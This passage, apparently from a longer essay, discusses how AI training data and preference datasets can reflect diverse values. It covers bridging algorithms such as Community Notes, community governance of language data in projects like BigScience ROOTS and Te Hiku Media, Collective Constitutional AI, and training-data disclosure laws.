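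In every country, many people preferred answers near the balanced ones, but substantial numbers preferred each combination of values. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

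The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant preferred the ordinary Llama answer, so it gives little information about people who were happy with that answer, and the other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. The range also varied with the language, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Still, the result shows that collecting answers from many models adds less variety than a developer might expect.

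Developers usually get several candidate answers by sampling from a model repeatedly, with a temperature setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. The resulting answers differ more in wording than in values. Averaged across models, a set of four answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. The shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt didn't mention traditional or survival values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling because one secular answer in the set makes another less likely.

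They also tested whether a model can learn more from such sets. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of preferences from people in 75 countries, and had GPT-4o pick the answer that best fitted a target value, such as tradition. Models trained on ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, gave new answers that beat their old ones on the target value about half the time, no better than chance. When the training samples were deliberately different answers from a single model, the new answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn to give answers GPT-4o rates as traditional, but not that traditional people would like those answers.

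Zhang and colleagues used this kind of sampling to collect a dataset called Community Alignment, with raters in the same five countries.

| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Ratings stored by person | No | Yes | Yes |
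| Raters for each prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Ten or more people judged some of the same prompts, so a developer can see how opinions on a single question differ. In PRISM, by contrast, two raters might disagree only because they saw different questions. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice, which helps to distinguish a considered view from a misreading. But none of the five countries is in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. A language model also wrote the traditional answers, so a religious rater may have had to choose between secular advice and a secular model's imitation of religious advice.

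### PLURAL and other datasets from 2026

Recruiting raters in every country is slow and expensive. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started instead from the Integrated Values Survey, in which interviewers had already questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers kept only questions about what people ought to do or value, and left out those about habits, such as how often someone goes to church. They then chose 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the country's mix of sex, age and education.

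A language model turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. If a woman told the interviewer that family matters more to her than work, one dilemma might have a user ask whether to take a job abroad, and the preferred reply would advise the user to stay near their parents. This produced about 500,000 examples, or 250 per person.

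The generated replies kept much of the variety in the survey answers. A simple program could guess which of five countries someone came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated replies. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each country's examples and compared the models' answers with a different study of national values, based on middle managers. Training brought the answers closer to the managers' values by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India).

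They also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. Raters preferred the trained model to the original with a probability of 66%. In India and Brazil, they preferred it to a model trained on Community Alignment with a probability of 57%, which could have been due to chance. The researchers picked questions on which the two models differed most, so people would probably notice less difference in ordinary use.

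However, training lost most of the recorded disagreement. The models kept only about 18% of the variation between countries, or 30% when trained on the preferred replies without the rejected ones. The models are also meant to match a national average, which hides disagreement within India, just as a global average hides how India differs from other countries.

PLURAL doesn't separate reasonable views from others. If someone told an interviewer that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies that defend that view. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't impose their own values and leave others to decide which views to include. A developer who trains on the whole dataset without making that decision includes all of them by default.

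In one regression in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), harm ratings varied with a measure of survival and self-expression values, but not clearly with the rater's gender. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) builds a test of pluralism from written arguments instead of ratings, so it can include the reasons for a view. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists VITAL, a 2025 dataset about disagreements in healthcare.

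### Bridging

These datasets all preserve disagreement, whereas bridging algorithms look for the judgements that people share despite it. The best-known example is Birdwatch, which Twitter tested from January 2021 and later renamed Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. At first, Twitter recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large group with one political view could get its favourite notes recommended.

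Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced the rule with a model that predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is how lenient rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n seems to people in general. The numbers f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two viewpoints match and negative if they clash. The software searches for the values of all these numbers that best reproduce the existing ratings, without separate data on anyone's politics, and then ranks the notes by i_n alone.

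Suppose 20 people rate two notes, and the software has calculated that 16 of them lean one way (f_u = +1) and 4 lean the other way (f_u = −1). A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. To keep the example simple, assume μ is 0.5 and all raters are equally lenient, so i_u is 0.

| | "Helpful" from the 16 | "Helpful" from the 4 | Share of all raters | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
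| Note A | 16 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 12 | 3 | 75% | 0.25 | 0 |

For note A, the model must satisfy 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 for the larger group and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0 for the smaller one. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0, so f_n = 0.5. In the model, the note's viewpoint accounts for all of its popularity. For note B, each group's average rating is 0.75, so i_n = 0.25 and f_n = 0. The bridging model therefore ranks note B above note A, the reverse of the ranking from a simple count.

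In this simple case, μ + i_n is the equal-group average, which is 0.5 for note A and 0.75 for note B. Bridging can therefore give two camps equal weight without data on raters' religion or sexuality, because it infers the camps from their ratings.

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the method by surveying representative samples of its users. People of different political affiliations found the selected notes helpful, and more helpful than notes chosen by the 84% rule. People who saw a note were less likely to agree with the misleading claim, and the effect was about as large as with professional fact-checks. On Twitter itself, people who saw a note were also less likely to share the post. This is good evidence that the notes persuade people, though it doesn't directly measure how many notes are accurate. Earlier research on accuracy is mixed. Wojcik and colleagues cite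 one study in which the ratings of small, politically balanced groups predicted fact-checkers' verdicts, and another in which well-informed crowds did worse than professionals.

In the first 45 weeks, 2,558 people wrote notes on 10,321 Twitter posts, a tiny fraction of the total. A note needed at least five ratings to receive any status, and a note that splits its raters along political lines scores badly however many ratings it gets. So the posts people argue about most may be the least likely to get a note that scores well.

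### Agreement between opponents isn't truth

Bridging fails as a test for truth because it can score false notes high and true notes low. If both camps believe that we use only 10% of our brains, a note that repeats the myth will get a high i_n. If 95% of one camp but only 15% of the other accept a well-supported correction, its i_n in the example above would be 0.05, far below note B's. A party could keep a note about an embarrassing fact from scoring well by persuading its supporters to reject it.

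The method also depends on who does the rating. Two rival parties of slave owners in 1850 could have agreed that slavery was natural, and the enslaved people who disagreed wouldn't have been among the raters. Even when people from a minority take part, the model may miss their objections if those objections don't follow the main political divide. A curator who used bridging to select whole pages would lose most dissent, including Frederick Douglass's speech about the Fourth of July.

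It is more promising for writing labels. The curator couldn't find a label for Leviticus that both the pastor and the gay man would consider fair, but she could have volunteers propose several and ask religious and gay raters which ones describe the passage fairly. A label with a high i_n would be one that both groups could accept, and it wouldn't need to settle whether the passage is right. She should still have any factual claims in the label checked separately.

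### Recording disagreement on the page

A curator could attach the ratings to the document instead of using them to delete it. The label on a sermon might read: "Christian sermon on sexual ethics. 27 of 30 gay raters and 3 of 70 straight raters called it harmful." A model that learned from such labels might be able to tell a user that a text offends some people and not others. It couldn't learn this if the sermon were deleted or labeled only "harmless".

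Nobody seems to have trained a model on web pages with labels like this, so we don't know whether it would work. It might, since detailed labels helped models learn faster in *Beyond URLs*. The labels would also need to describe groups of raters, because a public file listing each rater's sexuality and religion could put raters in danger.

Curators could also label the values that a page expresses. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues) presents a method for automatically extracting these values and checking which other texts they support or conflict with. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) built a database that also records how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. They found that language models are bad at scoring this strength directly. When several models scored the same texts from −10 to 10, they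 disagreed in 48% of cases about whether the text supported or opposed the value.

Asking which of two texts expresses a value more strongly worked better. Kim and colleagues combined many such comparisons with a formula that gives each text a strength θ, so that the chance of text 1 ranking above text 2 is

e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂).

The chance is 50% if the strengths are equal and 88% if text 1 is stronger by 2. This reduced disagreement about the direction to 29%, which is still high for a label that billions of pages might carry. A value label also leaves out how readers react. The pastor and the gay man could agree that the sermon strongly expresses religious duty and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

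### Can this work for pretraining?

Developers can't have 100 people rate each of the billions of pages in a training set, so they would have to collect ratings for a sample and train a classifier to predict the rest, as with educational value.

The sample itself is affordable. If 30 people, ten from each of three groups, rated each of 100,000 pages, that would make 3 million ratings, about 13 times the number of comparisons in Community Alignment. At one minute per rating, the work would take 50,000 hours. It would cost between $1.4 million and $4.5 million at the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid. Using 20 groups instead of three would cost nearly seven times as much, which gives developers a financial reason to recognise fewer groups.

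The classifier's errors are a bigger worry. Obi and colleagues used 6,501 hand-labelled texts to train a classifier that labelled about 410,000 more. People checked 500 of its labels and found 84% correct. At that rate, about 1.6 billion of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would get a wrong label. These annotators had agreed on the definitions beforehand, whereas a classifier for moral disagreement would have to predict several groups' reactions to each page. Its errors would probably be worst for small groups and for pages unlike those in the sample. A developer could check this by keeping some of each group's real ratings out of the training data and reporting the error for each group separately.

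Some methods for rating answers don't work for web pages. Raters in Community Alignment compare four replies to the same question, but two web pages rarely answer the same question. Raters can still compare pages on a single value, for example by judging whether a sermon or a recipe expresses more religious duty.

A well-labelled pretraining set may not be enough to make a model reflect disagreement. Sorensen found that current methods of teaching models to follow instructions narrow their range of answers, so they reflect a population's range less well than before. PLURAL's country models lost most of the differences between countries in a similar way. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement would therefore have to do so in post-training too. Post-training uses far less text, so people can rate a much larger share of it. In pretraining, the developer could use human raters only for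 pages on which the classifier predicts that groups will disagree, such as the sermon, and let software rate the others, such as the pumpkin contest.

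## Can communities govern the data that models learn from?

When a developer pays people to rate web pages, the developer chooses the pages, writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers. The healer could work as a rater and still have no say in how her own page is used. Some projects have tried to give communities more control over the data.

### Five powers

Suppose the healer's village keeps a small archive of its remedies, prayers and stories, and a developer wants to train a model on it. The village could have any of five powers.

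| Power | What the village could do | What the power depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | Add texts to the training data | The developer accepts texts that its usual filters would drop |
| Set criteria | Decide what counts as a good text about village life | The developer builds the village's rule into its software |
| Veto | Keep a prayer out before training starts | Nobody else has a copy |
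| Withdraw | Take back a text that it had allowed earlier | The developer knows where every copy went |
| Share in benefits | Receive money, or free tools in its own language | A contract or a law |

A project can look generous while giving communities only the first power. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026) point out in *Plurification in/of language technology* that language technology can become extractive when developers treat communities only as sources of data, not as co-designers or beneficiaries.

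It isn't obvious who should use these powers for the village. The healer may want her page in the training data. Her cousin may think the prayer is too sacred for a machine, and her granddaughter in the capital may want a chatbot that knows about the tea. If the developer negotiates only with the village council, the council can overrule all three. One solution is to give different powers to different people. For example, the healer could withdraw her own account of the remedy, while the village decides together about the prayer, which no single person wrote.

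### How language groups chose the text for ROOTS

BigScience, a research project that began in 2021 and lasted about a year and a half, is the most complete documented attempt to share such powers. More than 1,000 researchers took part, and they used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) describes BLOOM's training data, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

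The project committed itself to value pluralism in an ethical charter. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, explain that people may order the charter's values differently but may not treat any of them as less important. They borrowed the Confucian principle of harmony to describe how people with different priorities could work together. Participants discussed drafts in meetings every two weeks and in written comments, then adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for the debates but gave them less room to object to individual points.

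This kind of pluralism mostly concerns how colleagues treat each other, so it wouldn't settle what a curator should do with the pastor's sermon. The groups that handled data therefore wrote their own list, which Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022) set out in *Social Context of LLMs*. Under it, communities should be able to control whether their language data enters public resources, and local values should take precedence in local decisions.

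To find text, BigScience held events with regional groups such as Machine Learning Tokyo and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Participants listed 252 sources, including newspapers, book collections and existing datasets, with at least 21 for each language category. They also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical range. Sources that people chose, including program code, made up 62% of the finished corpus. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a dataset extracted from Common Crawl.

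Native speakers also helped set criteria for the crawled text. In each of 13 languages, they picked filter thresholds using a tool that showed which pages would be removed. The filters removed 5% of the Basque pages and 49% of the Bengali ones. Contributors also wrote their own lists of forbidden words. Their instructions were to target pornographic spam rather than all sexual language, and to let some spam through rather than remove good pages. C4's single English blocklist had no such safeguard for pages of sexual health advice.

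But engineers' rules could exclude websites that a community had chosen. Participants suggested 614 websites, and BigScience retrieved text from 539 of them through Common Crawl's archives. After cleaning the text, it dropped every site with less than 2 megabytes, which left 147 datasets. Two megabytes is roughly two million letters, so BigScience would have dropped the healer's website even if every Wolof speaker in the project had recommended it.

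Asking people for sources also couldn't make up for text that doesn't exist in digital form. Despite Masakhane's help, African languages (as linguists group them, without Arabic) supplied 0.4 gigabytes, about 0.03% of the text in human languages. English supplied 30% of the whole corpus.

The project included a web crawl even though this conflicted with its own values of consent and privacy. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, since it is nearly impossible to find everyone whose writing is in a crawl. They explain that earlier models had relied on crawled text, so leaving it out would have made comparisons difficult, and that the chosen sources were about a third short of the amount needed to make good use of the supercomputer. Some of the chosen sources had the same consent and privacy problem. For example, much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another web-based collection.

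The volunteers weren't elected either. BigScience included only languages for which enough speakers could spare the time, and the Bengali speakers who chose the thresholds were in effect deciding for more than 200 million people, most of whom had probably never heard of the project. Their knowledge of Bengali let them judge whether a filter removed normal text, which a team without Bengali speakers couldn't have done, but it didn't give them a mandate to settle moral disputes among Bengali speakers.

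### A governing body for language data

BigScience also designed an international body to look after the data once the project was over. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, call it a Data Stewardship Organization and describe six roles in the system around it:

- **Rights-holders**, such as the healer, decide whether to share their data.
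- **Providers**, such as the village archive, make a collection available.
- **Hosts**, such as a national library, store collections and control access to them.
- **Modelers** train models or do research with the data.
- **Helpers**, such as lawyers and advocacy groups, check that decisions respect people's rights.
- **The organisation itself** brings the others together and maintains standard licences and tools.

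Each licence passes its conditions on to the next user. If the village allows only non-profit research, the library must put that condition in its agreement with every modeler, and it can add others. Modelers may not pass copies on. If the healer finds a page of hers in the collection that she never agreed to share, she can ask the library to remove it. Modelers may also have to replace their copy with the library's latest version after a fixed time, so that the deleted page doesn't survive in old copies. The library should be in the village's region, where it is more likely to understand the request and work under the same laws.

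The plan lets communities use their own licences, such as a Māori one. A village without a lawyer could use the standard licence, but Jernite and colleagues warn that people who write standards tend to protect their own interests first. Jernite and colleagues drew their initial values from the project's working documents and compared them with human rights treaties. They then added local knowledge and participation because neither source could represent everyone. As a safeguard, they want the values to change in response to feedback.

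Little of this seems to have taken effect. In June 2022, BigScience was still building the organisation. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes what followed as a partial implementation. Researchers could apply for access to the full corpus, and anyone could search its text and send feedback through a public page. The healer could therefore have checked whether her page was in ROOTS, which she can't do with most commercial training sets.

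Even if the whole system worked, withdrawal would remove only the stored data. BLOOM's internal numbers reflect all of its training text, so nobody can remove the healer's page from them. A developer could retrain the model without the page, but doing so for every request would cost too much. It could also try to suppress what the model learned, though O'Brien and colleagues found that further training undid such suppression much sooner than it undid the effects of filtering. Withdrawal therefore mainly keeps data out of future models. Communities that want to keep something out of a model altogether need a veto before training begins. A developer could make withdrawals more useful by announcing the date of its next training run.

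### Choosing sources for trillions of tokens

ROOTS is small by current standards. Its 485 chosen datasets hold about 1 terabyte, or 2 gigabytes each on average. At four bytes per token, the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would fill about 24 terabytes. A curator would need around 12,000 sources of the same average size to match that, and probably many more, because most websites are far smaller than a newspaper archive.

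Some of the five powers are easier to exercise at this scale than others. People can agree on a rule and let software apply it to billions of pages that they couldn't inspect themselves. Once the Basque speakers had chosen their thresholds, applying them to ten times as much text would have taken no more of their time. A community can also veto a whole archive with one decision. Individual withdrawals are harder because someone has to check each request and find every copy.

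As with ratings, developers could consult people only about the texts where their judgement matters most, such as a village's prayers, which make up a tiny part of any training set.

### Indigenous data and the right to refuse

Researchers have long encouraged each other to make data easy to find and reuse, but the best-known statement of this goal, the FAIR principles, doesn't cover who should make decisions about the data. Indigenous scholars wrote the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) as a complement. Under these principles, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes them, a people should govern data about itself as a collective, and individual consent is not enough. A dataset can therefore be completely open and still violate a community's authority over data about itself.

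Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to several Māori tribes, exercises this kind of authority. In 2018, it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded roughly 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software for Māori. It controls the recordings and shares them under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which means that Te Hiku cares for them on behalf of the people they came from but doesn't own them. Anyone who wants to use them needs permission, and the benefits should go back to Māori. Te Hiku has turned down a company that offered to buy Māori speech by the hour.

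This arrangement includes all five powers, and the veto works because Te Hiku holds the recordings. It doesn't work for Māori speech already on the public web. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the web, including more than 1,000 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected that this repeated the history of outsiders taking Māori resources without asking. But Te Hiku's licence binds only those who accept it, and OpenAI didn't have to accept it because it didn't need Te Hiku's recordings.

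A community may have good reasons to keep some knowledge out of training data. Some prayers are meant only for certain people or occasions, and a chatbot trained on them would recite them to anyone. But if Māori institutions withhold their best recordings, commercial models may be trained on worse ones and produce poor Māori. Members of the community may also disagree about whether to refuse. A young Māori speaker in London, for example, might prefer having a good commercial model to withholding the recordings on principle.

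A community that controls data about itself can also use that control to silence dissenters. If the pastor's church could veto any text about life in the church, it could keep the memoir of the gay man who grew up there out of the training data, even though the story is his own. A narrower rule would let a community veto only what it made or holds in common, such as a liturgy or an oral history, and leave members free to publish what they write about it. This rule would sometimes fail to protect a secret that a member reveals, but it would at least stop leaders from using data governance to control their critics.

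### Masakhane, Common Voice and SpeakLeash

Masakhane's members do research on their own languages, so they can set criteria that an outside company might never consider. They have built translation systems and a dataset that marks the names of people and places in news articles in ten African languages. Participants gain tools, skills and credit as authors. However, once a dataset is public, anyone can use it, and large companies have the most computing power to do so.

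Common Voice, a Mozilla project, collects recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud and asks other volunteers to check them. Mozilla has released the recordings into the public domain. Garrido-Merchán considers it one of the clearest examples of people producing AI training data together, and contrasts it with LAION-5B, a large collection of images and captions from the web, whose openness did not resolve disputes about consent and harmful content. A Common Voice speaker has at least chosen to take part. But releasing data into the public domain gives up the power to refuse particular uses, so a speaker can't allow a school to use her voice and forbid an arms company. Te Hiku's licence preserves that choice, but makes the data harder for small, well-meaning groups to use.

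Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects. They found that outsiders usually have few ways to take part early on and many more after a model's release. SpeakLeash, a Polish group that collects text and trains models in Polish, involved the public earlier. It asked people to judge whether texts were toxic and reportedly received over 60,000 responses. Polish speakers can recognise insults that an English classifier would miss in translation. But one person may have given many responses, and volunteers for a survey about toxicity may not resemble other Poles. The participants also influenced only one criterion, toxicity, and did not decide what the project would do with toxic texts.

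### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a language model. The sample was similar to the US population in age, gender, income and region. Anthropic already trained its models using a written set of principles, called a constitution. A model revises its own answers to follow the principles, then compares pairs of answers to produce ratings for further training. The participants helped set criteria for the training data that a model would generate, but had no say over which web pages it had been trained on.

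They used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then estimated each group's chance of agreeing with a statement as

P_g = (1 + agreements in group g) / (2 + votes in group g),

and multiplied the groups' results to get a score for consensus. Suppose the groups are equally large, and 95% of one and 40% of the other agree with a statement. With many votes, it scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 65% of each group supports scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 and ranks higher, although slightly fewer people support it overall. Like the bridging method behind Community Notes, this rewards agreement between groups that usually disagree.

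The organisers removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as instructions for a model. They found that about half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on access for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The organisers left out statements about whether the common good matters more than individual liberty, because these divided the two groups. The resulting principles therefore reflected what the groups agreed on, but gave the model no guidance on an important conflict between values.

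Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. This suggests that developers can use public input without making a model worse, though the public's constitution differed from the company's in wording and length as well as in values.

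The experiment had a modest effect on later models. Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024. Its staff led the writing of the much longer constitution published in January 2026, and consulted outside experts but didn't hold a public vote. OpenAI funded ten experiments with public input in 2023, including the moral graph. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules that differed from their answers. In each case, the company decided which suggestions to adopt.

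Treating the vote as advice may be defensible, because a vote by 1,000 people doesn't give them the right to govern everyone else. But it gives participants less power than a binding vote would. A company that wanted to share control could promise in advance to adopt any principle with enough support from every group, or to publish its reasons for rejecting one.

### What a working commons needs

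| Project | Set criteria | Veto | Withdraw | Share in benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS | Sources, and filters for 13 languages | Not over crawled text | Planned, and partly carried out | A public model, but no payments |
| Te Hiku | Yes | Yes, over recordings it holds | Yes, from its own archive | Yes, under the licence |
| Masakhane | Yes, for its own datasets | Before publication | Hardly, after publication | Skills, credit and tools |
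| Common Voice | Checking recordings | By not taking part | Not from copies others already have | Free data for everyone |
| SpeakLeash | Judgements of toxicity | No | No general power | Models in Polish |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles, subject to the company's approval | No | No | None promised |

All six let people contribute something, but only Te Hiku combines this with firm control over later use. Garrido-Merchán helps explain why that is difficult. He applies the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed together, some for centuries. She found that the lasting ones tended to share eight features, including clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions. Although copying a text doesn't use it up as catching a fish does, somebody still has to clean, document and store it, and defend its licence.

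Boundaries specify which data a community governs and who belongs to the community. Te Hiku can draw a boundary around its recordings but would have much more trouble drawing one around the Māori language, which people speak far beyond its tribes. A clear boundary also helps dissenters by showing them which decisions apply to them. Some proposals make it easier for them to leave. In a data trust, for example, a trustee has a legal duty to manage people's data in their interest, and people who dislike the terms could move to a different trust.

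Monitoring means finding out whether users follow the rules. If a fisherman takes too much, his neighbours may see the boat, but a model that a developer trains on the village's archive without permission may never repeat a recognisable sentence from it. To detect this, the village would need access to the developer's records, or an auditor with that access.

Graduated sanctions start small and grow with the offence. A library that hosts the archive could first warn a developer that ignores a removal request, then deny it the next version of the data, and finally end the licence and go to court. Garrido-Merchán judges that sanctions are among the least developed parts of existing AI projects, many of which can only exclude an offender or do nothing. Exclusion doesn't stop a company that already has a copy of the data from using it. He presents these ratings as his own reading of the evidence,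 not as measurements.

Communities can also lose control of a commons from within. Members have to attend meetings and read proposals, so decisions tend to fall to those with time or money. Garrido-Merchán warns that the rich can take over where members' votes depend on how many digital tokens they hold. More subtly, a developer could weaken the community's control by paying the salaries of the people who are supposed to refuse its requests. Limited terms of office, published accounts and funding from several sources would reduce this risk, but they make the commons more expensive to run.

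Ostrom's principles also don't guarantee good values. A community could have clear boundaries, honest monitors and fair sanctions, and use them to exclude every text by a religious minority.

### What disclosure laws reveal

Communities can't monitor developers who keep their training data secret. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary covering twelve categories, such as the types of data, how the developer acquired them, and whether they include personal or copyrighted material. The European Union's AI Act also requires a summary of training content.

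In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that transparency laws can show what is in a dataset without showing why the developer chose it. OpenAI's summary mentions public internet sources, licensed datasets, machine-written text, and data from users and paid labellers. The healer can't tell from this whether OpenAI used her page or what standard it had to meet. California's categories include cleaning and filtering, but a developer can say in a high-level summary that it filtered for quality and leave out the classifier's instructions and cut-off.

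AI companies also make important choices when they collect data, before any filtering. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and Orr notes that outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. If they follow links, as Common Crawl's crawler does, they may never reach a village website that nobody links to.

Orr also objects that developers often build datasets by trial and error and then describe the process as a neat series of steps, so readers can't see that someone could have chosen differently. If BigScience had reported only that it filtered the Bengali pages, readers wouldn't know that native speakers had picked the thresholds and could have picked others.

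Developers have reasons to disclose little about their training data. Detailed summaries could help copyright holders sue them, and xAI has argued in court that California's law exposes trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court denied its challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. Full disclosure could also harm the communities it is meant to help, for example by revealing to strangers where to find a restricted archive.

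A developer could protect both by keeping the texts private and publishing the standards it used to select them. For example, FineWeb-Edu's published prompt never mentions accuracy, and readers couldn't have learned that from a list of the dataset's websites.
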